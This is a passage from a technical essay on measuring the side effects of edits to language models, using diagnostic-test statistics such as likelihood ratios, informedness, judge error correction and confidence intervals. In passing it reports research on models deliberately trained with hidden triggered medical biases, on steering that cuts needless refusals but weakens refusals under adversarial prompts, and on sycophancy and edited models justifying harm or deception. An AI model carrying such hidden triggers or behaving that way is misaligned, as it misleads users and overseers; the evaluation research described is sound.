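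*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) looked for these effects in published meta-analyses. In eight of them (35%), sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence, and specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,909 studies and found the same pattern for specificity, but sensitivity was higher where the disease was more common.

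A test's specificity probably differs between family practices and hospitals because of their mix of patients, rather than prevalence itself. Family doctors refer people with symptoms to hospitals, so hospitals see more people with the disease. But hospital patients without the disease have symptoms too, and are more likely to test positive than healthy people are. In a simulation described in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, shifting the mix of patients changed sensitivity and specificity by 30% and the likelihood ratios by a factor of ten.

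The prostate test's specificity of 16% may be partly a spectrum effect. Every man in that study had a biopsy, so doctors presumably had some reason to suspect cancer in all of them. The same test would very likely have produced fewer false positives among men with no signs of cancer.

### Near and distant controls

A *distant control* is a prompt that has almost nothing to do with the edit's target, like the multiplication problem in the prime minister example. It is the counterpart of a healthy volunteer. A *near control* is a prompt that resembles the target in topic or form but whose answer should not change, like the question about Canada's prime minister.

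Suppose an edit disturbs 2% of distant control prompts and 40% of near ones. If a share w of the control prompts are near, the overall spillover rate is 0.02 + 0.38w, which ranges from 2% when all are distant to 40% when all are near.

| Near controls in the test set | Spillover rate | J | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.88 | 45 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 0.84 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 21.0% | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0.50 | 2.3 |

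The edited model is the same in every row, but its likelihood ratio is well above 10, the medical rule of thumb for strong evidence, in the first row and well below it in the last. The mix of controls can also change which of two edits has the lower spillover rate. A second edit that disturbs 10% of both kinds of control has a higher spillover rate than this one if fewer than 21% of the controls are near, and a lower rate if more than 21% are.

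Readers can correct for the effect of the in-scope share on precision and F1, but they cannot correct for the effect of the mix of controls, because they cannot recover the 2% and the 40% from an overall figure of 21%.

The two effects may occur together in practice. A chatbot on a news site probably gets more questions about the British prime minister than a coding assistant does, and more questions about other politicians too. The edit would then have lower specificity where in-scope prompts are more common, which is the pattern Leeflang and colleagues found in medicine.

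### New controls for old knowledge edits

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration with real models, and it changed only the control prompts. It started from the CounterFact benchmark, whose control prompts are about subjects related to the edited one. For example, one edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and a control prompt is about Montesquieu's native language. The paper's new benchmark, CounterFact+, puts a sentence stating the edit in front of the same control prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

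They suspected that mentioning the edited subject would bring out side effects. After a ROME edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, for instance, a small model that had just read the word "Louvre" also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The table shows how often GPT-J, with one edit at a time, gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one:

| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
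|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

On the original controls, MEMIT scored only one percentage point below the unedited model and was the best of the three methods. With the extra sentence, MEMIT scored 23 points below the unedited model, and fine-tuning scored highest of the three. The sentence alone lowered the unedited model's score by 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent text from the prompt. Comparing with the unedited model is therefore even more important when the controls are hard.

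The new ranking does not show that fine-tuning is the better method. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that fine-tuning does worse than ROME and MEMIT on paraphrases of the edited fact, so it may have had fewer side effects partly because it made weaker edits. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT also stayed slightly ahead of fine-tuning on CounterFact+ when they measured specificity with KL divergence.

### Nearby behaviours in steering

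Studies of steering have mostly used distant controls. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, divide specificity into three kinds:

| Kind | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics |
| Control | Behaviour closely related to the target |
| Robustness | That related behaviour when the prompts are unusual or adversarial |

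Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight came with a test of general specificity, two with at least a partial test of control specificity, and none with a test of robustness. The "control" in "control specificity" means a related property, not just any control prompt.

In one of their own experiments, Goyal and Daumé steered models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering was meant to make the models answer these requests and still refuse harmful ones. Five steering methods, tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters, reduced the needless refusals. They did little damage to general abilities and largely preserved refusals of plainly harmful requests. However, they consistently made those refusals less robust to adversarial prompts, even when Goyal and Daumé had explicitly designed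 the steering method to preserve refusals.

Steering models to favor a supplied document over their own memory had the same result. The models still answered well from memory when there was no document, but irrelevant or misleading text was more likely to make them answer wrongly. In both experiments, a tester who checked only fluency, benchmarks and ordinary related prompts would have judged the steering specific.

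Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, cover a wider range of nearby behaviours, with 17 datasets in seven areas. They steered three models with five methods, in each case targeting harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and then measured every area that they had not targeted. Their score for side effects, *entanglement*, is the root mean square of the changes:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²],

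where y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of untargeted datasets. Squaring stops changes in opposite directions from cancelling. That matters here, because steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning.

Entanglement was highest with moral and political judgment and with social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), exceeding 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2% in all cases, so a tester who used only reasoning questions as controls would have missed nearly all of the entanglement.

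Entanglement still depends on the mix of datasets. Four of the 17 measure social behaviours, and a benchmark with more reasoning datasets would give the same steered models a better score. A single large change can also produce the same entanglement as many moderate ones. If one dataset out of 16 moves by 20 points and the others don't move, entanglement is 5 points, the same as if all 16 had moved by 5.

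An aggregate metric can fail to show that steering missed its target. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes steering against social stereotypes that worked as intended on pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs on fine-tuned models. Aggregate metrics did not show this difference.

### Matched controls

A *matched control* is the same as an in-scope prompt except for the feature that puts the prompt in scope. Matched controls are useful when an edit should apply only under a certain condition. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used them for *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods of finding it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B three biases in answering medical questions, such as choosing aggressive treatment whenever the patient is young. For each bias, they tested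 the model on 50 questions with the trigger (here, a young patient) and 50 with the trigger removed.

They accepted a model only if it gave the biased answer often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it. The minimum LR+ in the last column follows from their two limits:

| Bias | Unedited model, with / without trigger | Required with trigger | Allowed without trigger | Minimum LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
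| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Asian patient, low dose | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 15 |

These ratios compare how often the models give the biased answer, including cases where the unedited model would have given it anyway. That answer is sometimes medically correct. Subtracting the unedited model's rates raises the three minimum ratios to about 4, 6 and 27, which better reflect the effect of training. Only 163 of the 603 trained models met both limits.

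A low rate of biased answers without the trigger does not guarantee that training preserved the model's other behaviour. In one variant of the training for the low-dose bias, this rate was 0.11, compared with 0.24 in the unedited model, but 70% of the responses contained no readable answer. A tester who counted only biased answers would have concluded that the change was highly specific.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested general abilities, and their results show how much measured specificity can depend on how close the control prompts are to the targeted behavior. Models given the age bias by fine-tuning on example answers kept 98% of the original model's chat quality score and 93% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test, but only 74% of its accuracy on ordinary medical questions.

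Matched controls can also show that an edit is selective. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, replaced the internal activations for one fact in Qwen3.5-27B and asked the model whether certain options were permitted. The replacement changed 50 of the 64 judgments that depended on the fact and worsened one of the 64 that did not. If no other judgments in the second group changed, LR+ is 50.

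Another experiment in the same paper shows that controls are more informative if they have the same form as the prompts on which the edit succeeds. Sun and Kazakov trained small additions to the model's activations that made it select a particular option from a menu, which raised correct selections from 35 to 119 out of 128. The edited model answered yes-or-no questions exactly as the original did, even when the answers should have changed, so its perfect score on the questions whose answers should have stayed the same was uninformative. Menu prompts did reveal a side effect. When Sun and Kazakov rearranged the facts in the menus, the model picked an option that it had learned in training, but that was now wrong, 33 times out of 128, up from 6.

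### Consistency training and correct cues

The choice of controls can also reverse the conclusion about a family of methods. Language models often change their answer when the user adds a cue such as "I believe the answer is B", even if B is wrong. *Consistency training* is meant to prevent this by training a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. But cues are sometimes right, so a good fix would stop the model from following wrong cues without making it ignore correct ones.

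*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of consistency training, which differ in what they keep constant when a cue appears: the output text (BCT), the model's activations (ACT), its attention patterns (AttCT) or how often it gives the cued answer (RMCT). Earlier evaluations of these methods used only cues that named a wrong answer.

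Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a cue in front. They tested the models on 400 other questions, using six wordings of the cue in four positions. *Harmful-cue following* is how often a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer, among questions it would otherwise get right. *Helpful-cue following* is how often a correct cue makes the model answer correctly, among questions it would otherwise get wrong. The harmful drop and the helpful drop are the corresponding rates before training minus the rates after.

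The rule for the BCT variants on Llama, set in advance, was that a fix is selective if the harmful drop is at least 0.05 and the helpful drop is no more than half the harmful drop. Questions with wrong cues are the in-scope prompts and questions with correct cues are the controls, so the harmful drop stands for the intended change rate and the helpful drop for the spillover rate. The second condition therefore means that the positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is at least 2. The 0.05 minimum prevents a very weak fix from passing on its ratio alone.

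| Model and method | Harmful drop | Helpful drop | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 0.304 | 0.384 | 0.79 |
| Gemma, ACT | 0.252 | 0.309 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 0.212 | 0.280 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 0.377 | 0.416 | 0.91 |
| Llama, BCT | 0.041 | 0.146 | 0.28 |
| Llama, ACT | 0.186 | 0.247 | 0.75 |
| Llama, AttCT | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.74 |
| Llama, RMCT | 0.380 | 0.473 | 0.80 |

Every method's ratio is below 1, well short of 2, and every J is negative, because correct cues lost more influence than wrong ones. The drops in influence are net changes, so they can understate how many individual answers changed, but the calculation is the same for both kinds of cue.

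Part of the gap arises because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so helpful-cue following had more room to fall. Relative to their starting rates, the two drops were about equal for every method except BCT on Llama, which barely reduced harmful-cue following. Roughly equal relative drops still correspond to a ratio of about 1.

The two rates also come from different questions, so Gupta and colleagues ran another comparison on questions the model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They gave the model a cue to either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. With ACT on Gemma, the model followed 66% of the correct cues before training and 9% afterwards, compared with 58% and 4% of the wrong cues. Across all four methods and both models, the drop for correct cues minus the drop for wrong cues was between −2 and +7 percentage points.

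A tester who tested only questions with wrong cues would see a successful edit, since every method made the models follow the trained cue less. Adding questions with no cue as controls would not help much, because average accuracy on them fell by at most 0.05. These questions are distant controls for this edit because they lack the cue that training taught the model to ignore. The loss appears only on questions with a correct cue.

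Gupta and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy all of these training methods by ignoring the cue, and about 80% of the training cues were wrong. They tried two variants of BCT whose training targets depended on whether the cue was correct, but neither was selective. The variants mostly weakened the fix, so the models kept more of their response to both correct and wrong cues.

The choice of in-scope prompts also mattered. On Gemma, ACT removed 92% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the question, as in training, but only 9% (a drop of about 0.08) when the cue came at the very end. LR+, the ratio of the drop in harmful-cue following to the drop in correct-cue following, was higher at the end position, at about 3.4. Measured in log-odds, however, the two kinds of cue lost almost the same amount of influence there. The original model followed nearly all correct cues at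 the end of the prompt, and a rate close to 100% falls little for a given shift in log-odds, so testing only that position could make ACT look selective.

### Spillover that nobody listed

Every control discussed so far tests for something a researcher had thought of. Pope and colleagues, who found the drift towards Albanian politics after ten ROME edits, built their method to find changes that nobody had listed. It sorts a large bank of prompts into groups by topic and, for each group, describes one difference between the two models based on about 20 pairs of answers. A description counts as confirmed only if it helps the judge model tell the two models apart better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

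The first test of the method used planted differences. A model was instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or trait, and the method searched for the difference on prompts about other subjects. The search recovered the persona in every run, but on average only 65% of the topic groups revealed it. An instruction to play a persona probably also has more obvious effects than most edits.

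For the ten ROME edits, the number of confirmed descriptions depended heavily on the prompts:

| Prompt bank | Descriptions tested | Confirmed after knowledge edits | Confirmed after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0 |
| Texts about people and groups (BOLD) | 50 | 37 | 10 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 15 | 13 | 1 |

The numbers are averages over three runs, rounded to whole descriptions. Besides the political drift, the edited model tended to turn conversations into assessments, with diagnostic labels and rating scales, and was more likely to justify harm or deception. Pope and colleagues suspect that the format of the questions used for the edits caused the shift toward assessments. A tester checking an edit about the capital of Albania would probably not write control prompts to detect rating scales.

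The last column is for a version of Llama2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The search found nothing on the personality prompts. On BOLD, it found that the model more often left answers blank, gave people the wrong roles or invented vague stories. These differences were mild, but a tester who used only the personality prompts would have reported no side effects.

An automated search costs only about nine cents per description and relies less on the tester's imagination, but somebody still has to choose the prompt bank. Because the search looks at typical answers, it can miss failures that are rare or appear only under adversarial prompts. A confirmed description establishes that the answers differ in a recognisable way, but it does not give a spillover rate. To measure one, the tester can write new controls for that difference and count how many of them change.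 These controls should form a separate group, because the tester wrote them knowing that the edit caused trouble there.

### Reporting results by group

The simplest remedy is to report each group of controls separately, with its counts. Suppose the 900 controls for edits A and B consist of 500 distant, 300 near and 100 matched prompts, and the disturbed ones divide as follows:

| Controls | Changed by A | Changed by B | J, edit A | J, edit B | LR+, edit A | LR+, edit B |
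|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant (500) | 10 (2%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0.88 | 0.60 | 45 | 300 |
| Near (300) | 120 (40%) | 9 (3%) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Matched (100) | 50 (50%) | 8 (8%) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| All (900) | 180 (20%) | 18 (2%) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 4.5 | 30 |

A has a higher J than B on all controls together. In the separate rows, B has the higher J on near and matched controls, so A's overall lead comes from the distant ones. On matched controls, A's LR+ is also below 2, the ratio that corresponds to the criterion of Gupta and colleagues.

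With a separate spillover rate for each group of controls, readers can calculate the overall rate for any mix they expect. The overall rate is the sum of wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is group i's share of the controls and sᵢ is its spillover rate. In ordinary use, perhaps 99% of out-of-scope prompts would be distant, 0.9% near and 0.1% matched. Edit A would then disturb about 2.4% of them and edit B about 0.2%, compared with 20% and 2% in the test.

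Reporting separate rates for near and distant controls also prevents a mistake in comparing papers. Suppose one paper tests an edit that disturbs 2% of distant controls and 40% of near ones, and 20% of its controls are near. Its overall spillover rate is 9.6%. Another paper tests an edit that disturbs 1% of distant controls and 30% of near ones, but 80% of its controls are near, so its overall rate is 24.2%. The second edit looks far worse overall even though it does better on both kinds of control, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*.

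The groups will differ between papers because "near" is a matter of judgment. A report should give examples from each group, describe how the tester found or wrote the prompts, and mark any that the tester added after seeing the edited model's answers. The in-scope prompts need the same treatment, which for consistency training includes, for example, reporting a separate rate for each position of the cue.

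## Chance variation, judge errors and sample size

Even with well-chosen controls, some responses change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a different answer on a second run. If a model answers "Yes" with probability p and "No" otherwise, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 0.60 and 9.5% when p is 0.95.

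### Running the unedited model twice

Testers can reduce this variation, but not eliminate it, by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable token, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at this setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these differences were probably in wording only. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, the remaining variation occurs on the few items where two options are nearly tied, but a different choice early in a long response can change everything after it.

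Using only controls that the model answers with near certainty could avoid most of the noise, but the test would then understate spillover, because those answers are the hardest for an edit to flip.

It is better to measure the noise by running the unedited model twice and scoring the second run as if it came from an edited model. Suppose 9 of the 900 controls (1%) change between the two runs. If chance changes a share n of the responses that an edit leaves alone, and the edit itself changes a share e, then

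observed rate = e + (1 − e)n.

Edit B's observed spillover of 2% then corresponds to an e of about 1%, so half of its 18 disturbed controls are noise. Its positive likelihood ratio (LR+) rises from 30 to about 59, while its J rises only from 0.58 to 0.59. Edit A's LR+ rises only from 4.5 to 4.7. For an edit to a model's values, the in-scope prompts need the same baseline, because some of those answers also flip in the intended direction by chance.

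Both runs should use the software that will run the edited model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a steering study, does this by including a run with steering strength set to zero. That run also detects any differences between the study's copy of the model and the system that produced the original responses.

### Random edits of the same size

A *random edit* disturbs the model as much as the real edit but has no target. For steering, this means adding a vector as long as the real one but in a random direction. Raj tested 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, with 20 random directions for each. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. The random vectors changed it by an average of −0.001 to 0.004, depending on the model, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect.

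Vectors of equal length can disturb a model's outputs by different amounts, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, adjusted each random direction until it caused the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real vector. In their main experiment, which steered one layer of Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the random directions had on average 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so an average well above zero suggests that almost any disturbance raised this score. Raj also matched random directions by KL divergence and found almost no effect (at most 0.014 on any of four models), so researchers need to measure the baseline separately for each model and score.

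Another option is to rebuild the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples in each pair. This test is stricter than it looks, because some of the shuffled vectors still point largely in the same direction as the real one. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it. That may be why Raj's real vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 105 of the 109 cases, but exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors in only 79.

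Subtracting the noise between two unedited runs from the spillover rate makes sense, because the edit did not cause that noise. The spillover of a random edit should stay in the rate, because users experience that damage whether or not it depends on the edit's direction. The random-edit baseline instead shows how much of the *intended* change any disturbance of that size would have produced.

### Testing whether the responses changed

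When the model samples its answers, a tester can compare many responses to each prompt instead of one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* does this in four steps:

1. Sample k responses before the change and k after it.
2. Score the similarity in meaning of every pair within the "before" batch, and of every pair with one response from each batch.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of scores.
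4. Shuffle all 2k responses into two random batches, recalculate the distance, and repeat this B times.

If m of the B shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B). A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a distance that large.

In one of the paper's experiments, models give medical recommendations for prompts with altered patient details. Altering the cholesterol level enough to move the patient into another risk group should change the recommendation, but altering the patient's name should not. The true positive rate is the share of relevant alterations with a p-value below a chosen threshold, and the false positive rate is the same share for irrelevant ones. Of the models tested, Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when the allowed false positive rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest when it was 5%.

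An earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), reports how often the test flagged paraphrases that kept a question's meaning. At a threshold of 0.05, it flagged 5% of them for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 45% for MagicPrompt, a small model. Chance alone would produce the 5% rate for GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was less stable than GPT-3.5.

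The same test works for an edit if the "after" responses come from the edited model. But a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 45 of 900 controls even if the edit did nothing, more than twice the number that edit B disturbed. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, prevents this but requires at least 17,999 shuffles per prompt and misses more real changes. For estimating a spillover rate, it is simpler to run the test on two batches from the unedited model and use the result as the baseline.

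The measured rate also depends on k, the number of responses drawn, because a larger sample detects smaller shifts. The rates for two edits are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same k for both.

### Errors by the judge

The judge models that label responses as changed or unchanged are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts would probably vary less in clearer cases. A majority vote of 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run majority verdict with 95% probability.

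Voting doesn't remove errors that a judge makes consistently. Let q be the share of real changes that the judge labels as changes, and f the share of unchanged responses that it wrongly labels as changes. If the true rate of change in a group of prompts is x, the measured rate is

qx + f(1 − x) = f + (q − f)x.

Now subtract the measured spillover rate from the measured intended change rate. If q and f are the same in both groups, the f at the front cancels and leaves

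measured J = (q − f) × true J.

The factor q − f is the judge's own informedness. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this result for the difference between two models in how often they show some behaviour, and the algebra is the same for two groups of prompts. With a judge that has q = 0.90 and f = 0.10, every J shrinks by a factor of 0.80:

| | Intended change rate | Spillover rate | J | LR+ |
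|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, true | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 4.5 |
| Edit A, measured | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| Edit B, true | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 30 |
| Edit B, measured | 0.58 | 0.116 | 0.46 | 5.0 |

J keeps the ranking and most of the gap between the edits, but B's LR+ falls by a factor of six. The judge marks about 104 of B's controls as disturbed. Only 16 of these were actually disturbed, and the other 88 are errors among the 882 controls that did not change. Because LR+ divides by the rate of disturbed controls, and B's true rate is small, these errors lower its LR+ sharply. With this judge, no edit could have a measured LR+ above q/f = 9, even if it made every intended change and disturbed nothing.

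### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows q and f, the formula can be reversed:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (q − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from AI judges. For edit B's controls, it gives (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.02, which is correct. But small errors in f can change LR+ a lot. If the tester believed that f was 0.09, B's LR+ would be 19, and if the tester believed it was 0.11, LR+ would be 78. B's J would stay between 0.57 and 0.59.

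The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both groups, which seems doubtful for edits. On in-scope prompts the judge often checks for one specific new answer, while on controls it checks whether two free-form texts mean the same thing. If it wrongly reports a change for 15% of unchanged in-scope responses and 5% of unchanged controls, an edit that does nothing gets a J of 0.10 and an LR+ of 3.

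A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. A different estimator, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

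The same problem can arise when comparing two edits if one of them changes the model's style and the judge labels responses in that style less accurately. The safest check is to have people label a sample of each edited model's responses, separately for in-scope prompts and controls. Before using their automatic judge, Luo and colleagues required it to score at least 0.80 against human labels. It scored 0.56, so they stopped treating its verdicts as a test of their hypotheses.

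### Choosing a judge

Collot and colleagues also simulated the choice between judges. Each of 100,000 scenarios had three judges with random error rates and five models that broke a rule between 1% and 50% of the time. A tester scored the judges on labelled examples and picked the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of scenarios in which this was the judge that ranked the models best, and the average loss in ranking accuracy compared with the best judge:

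| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (equivalent to J) | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The simulation drew each judge's two rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real candidate judges would be more alike and harder to tell apart. The paper also gives different sample sizes for these figures: 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the main text, but 2,000 of each in the appendix.

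Even so, J is better justified for judges than for edits, because the equal weight it gives to the two kinds of error is arbitrary for an edit but follows from the formula for the measured difference for a judge. A tester who wants to report LR+, however, needs a judge with very few false positives. A judge with q = 0.70 and f = 0.01 has a J of only 0.69, but it would measure B's LR+ as 18 instead of 5.

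### Confidence intervals

Even a perfect judge sees only a limited number of prompts. With n₁ in-scope prompts, n₀ controls, an intended change rate t and a spillover rate s, the usual 95% confidence interval for informedness is

J ± 1.96 √[t(1 − t)/n₁ + s(1 − s)/n₀].

This gives 0.70 ± 0.06 for edit A and 0.58 ± 0.10 for edit B. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 in-scope prompts. Doubling the number of controls would hardly narrow B's interval, but 400 in-scope prompts would halve it to ± 0.05.

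For LR+, the calculation uses logarithms because ratios have a skewed distribution. The limits are LR+ divided by and multiplied by

exp(1.96 √[1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀]),

where a is the number of intended changes and c the number of disturbed controls. Edit A's ratio of 4.5 has an interval from 3.9 to 5.2, and edit B's ratio of 30 has one from about 18 to 49. Here the controls matter most, because B disturbed only 18 of them and the term 1/18 dominates the sum. A precise J therefore needs more in-scope prompts, while a precise LR+ for a clean edit needs more controls.

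Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent and that the tester fixed the edit in advance, because picking the best edit strength on the same data inflates the score. The formulas also become unreliable when a count is close to zero.

### When no control changes

If an edit disturbs none of n controls, the formula for J treats the spillover rate as exactly zero. A better approach is to find the highest rate that could plausibly produce no changes. With a true spillover rate s, the probability that all n controls stay the same is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of

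s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 40 controls that Clark wrote change, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on spillover is 7.2%. An edit that disturbs one unrelated answer in 14 could therefore leave all 40 unchanged. Showing that spillover is below 1% takes about 300 controls with no changes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Edit C changed 20 of 100 in-scope responses and none of 900 controls. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is therefore 0.33%, which puts its LR+ at roughly 60 or more. If it had been tested on only 40 controls and changed none, the upper limit would be 7.2%, and the lower limit on LR+ would be only about 0.20/0.072 = 2.8.

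These limits are correct only if the judge detects every change. If it detects only a fifth of them, the limit for 40 controls rises from 7% to 36%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge with roughly that detection rate on customer transactions, concludes that a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

### Variants of the same prompt

A hundred in-scope prompts may really be ten questions with ten paraphrases each. If an edit works on one paraphrase, it will probably work on the others, so the prompts contain less information than their number suggests. With m variants per question and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, n prompts are worth about

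n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 100 prompts are worth about 18, and edit A's interval widens from ± 0.06 to ± 0.14. Sampling more responses to the same prompt has the same limitation, because it reduces the noise on that prompt without adding a new one.

A *cluster bootstrap* handles this without an estimate of ρ. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all variants of each question together, then recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method for pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers, drawing whole papers each time. It also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each repetition, so that the interval included the uncertainty about the judge. With only ten questions, the bootstrap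 tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

### Comparing two edits on the same prompts

The J values of A and B may still differ even though their separate intervals overlap. If a tester had tried the edits on different prompts, the difference in J would be 0.12 ± 0.12, which barely excludes zero. When the tester runs both edits on the same prompts, the results can be compared prompt by prompt, and only prompts where the results differ contribute to the difference in J.

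For each group of prompts, let u be the share that only edit A changed and v the share that only edit B changed. The difference between the edits' rates is u − v, and its variance is [u + v − (u − v)²]/n. The variance of the difference in J is the sum of the two groups' variances.

Suppose that A changed every response that B changed. Then v is zero in both groups, and u is 0.30 among in-scope prompts and 0.18 among controls. The interval for the difference in J becomes 0.12 ± 0.09, which is entirely above zero. But if the edits overlapped as little as possible on the in-scope prompts, with 40 changed only by A and 10 only by B, the interval would be 0.12 ± 0.13, which includes zero.

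The four counts for each edit are identical in both cases, so readers cannot work out the right interval from the two tables. They need the outcome for every prompt, or at least u and v for each group.

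## Trade-off curves across edit strengths

Comparing A and B prompt by prompt shows which edit did better at the strengths the tester used. But most edits have an adjustable *edit strength*. A steering vector has a coefficient, fine-tuning has a number of training steps, and the knowledge editor MEMIT has a weight for preserving other knowledge. Edit B disturbs far fewer controls than A, but perhaps only because it is weaker. A tester can find out by measuring both rates at many strengths.

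### The ROC curve

Medical tests also have an adjustable setting, the cutoff for a positive result. Raising the cutoff above the 0.08 used in the prostate study would produce fewer false positives but miss more cancers. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the method during the Second World War.

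If the cutoff is so high that nobody tests positive, both rates are zero, and if it is so low that everybody does, both are one. Every ROC curve therefore runs from the bottom left corner of the plot to the top right. It never turns downwards, because lowering the cutoff can only add positive results.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher test result than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Like informedness (J), it does not depend on prevalence.

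### Raising the strength of an edit

A *trade-off curve* plots the intended change rate against the spillover rate as the strength of an edit varies. It looks like an ROC curve but does not have to behave like one. An ROC curve comes from applying different cutoffs to the same results, such as a set of blood tests, whereas each edit strength produces a different model, so the tester has to run every prompt again.

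A response that shows the intended change at one strength may lose it at a higher one. For example, a small push towards honesty might turn a lie into the truth, while a large push might turn the same answer into gibberish. Gibberish doesn't count as an intended change, but on a control it still counts as spillover. The curve can therefore rise at first and then fall towards the bottom right corner, where the edit has broken every response. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plotted curves of this general kind for steering methods and ended each one at the strength where the target concept was most evident.

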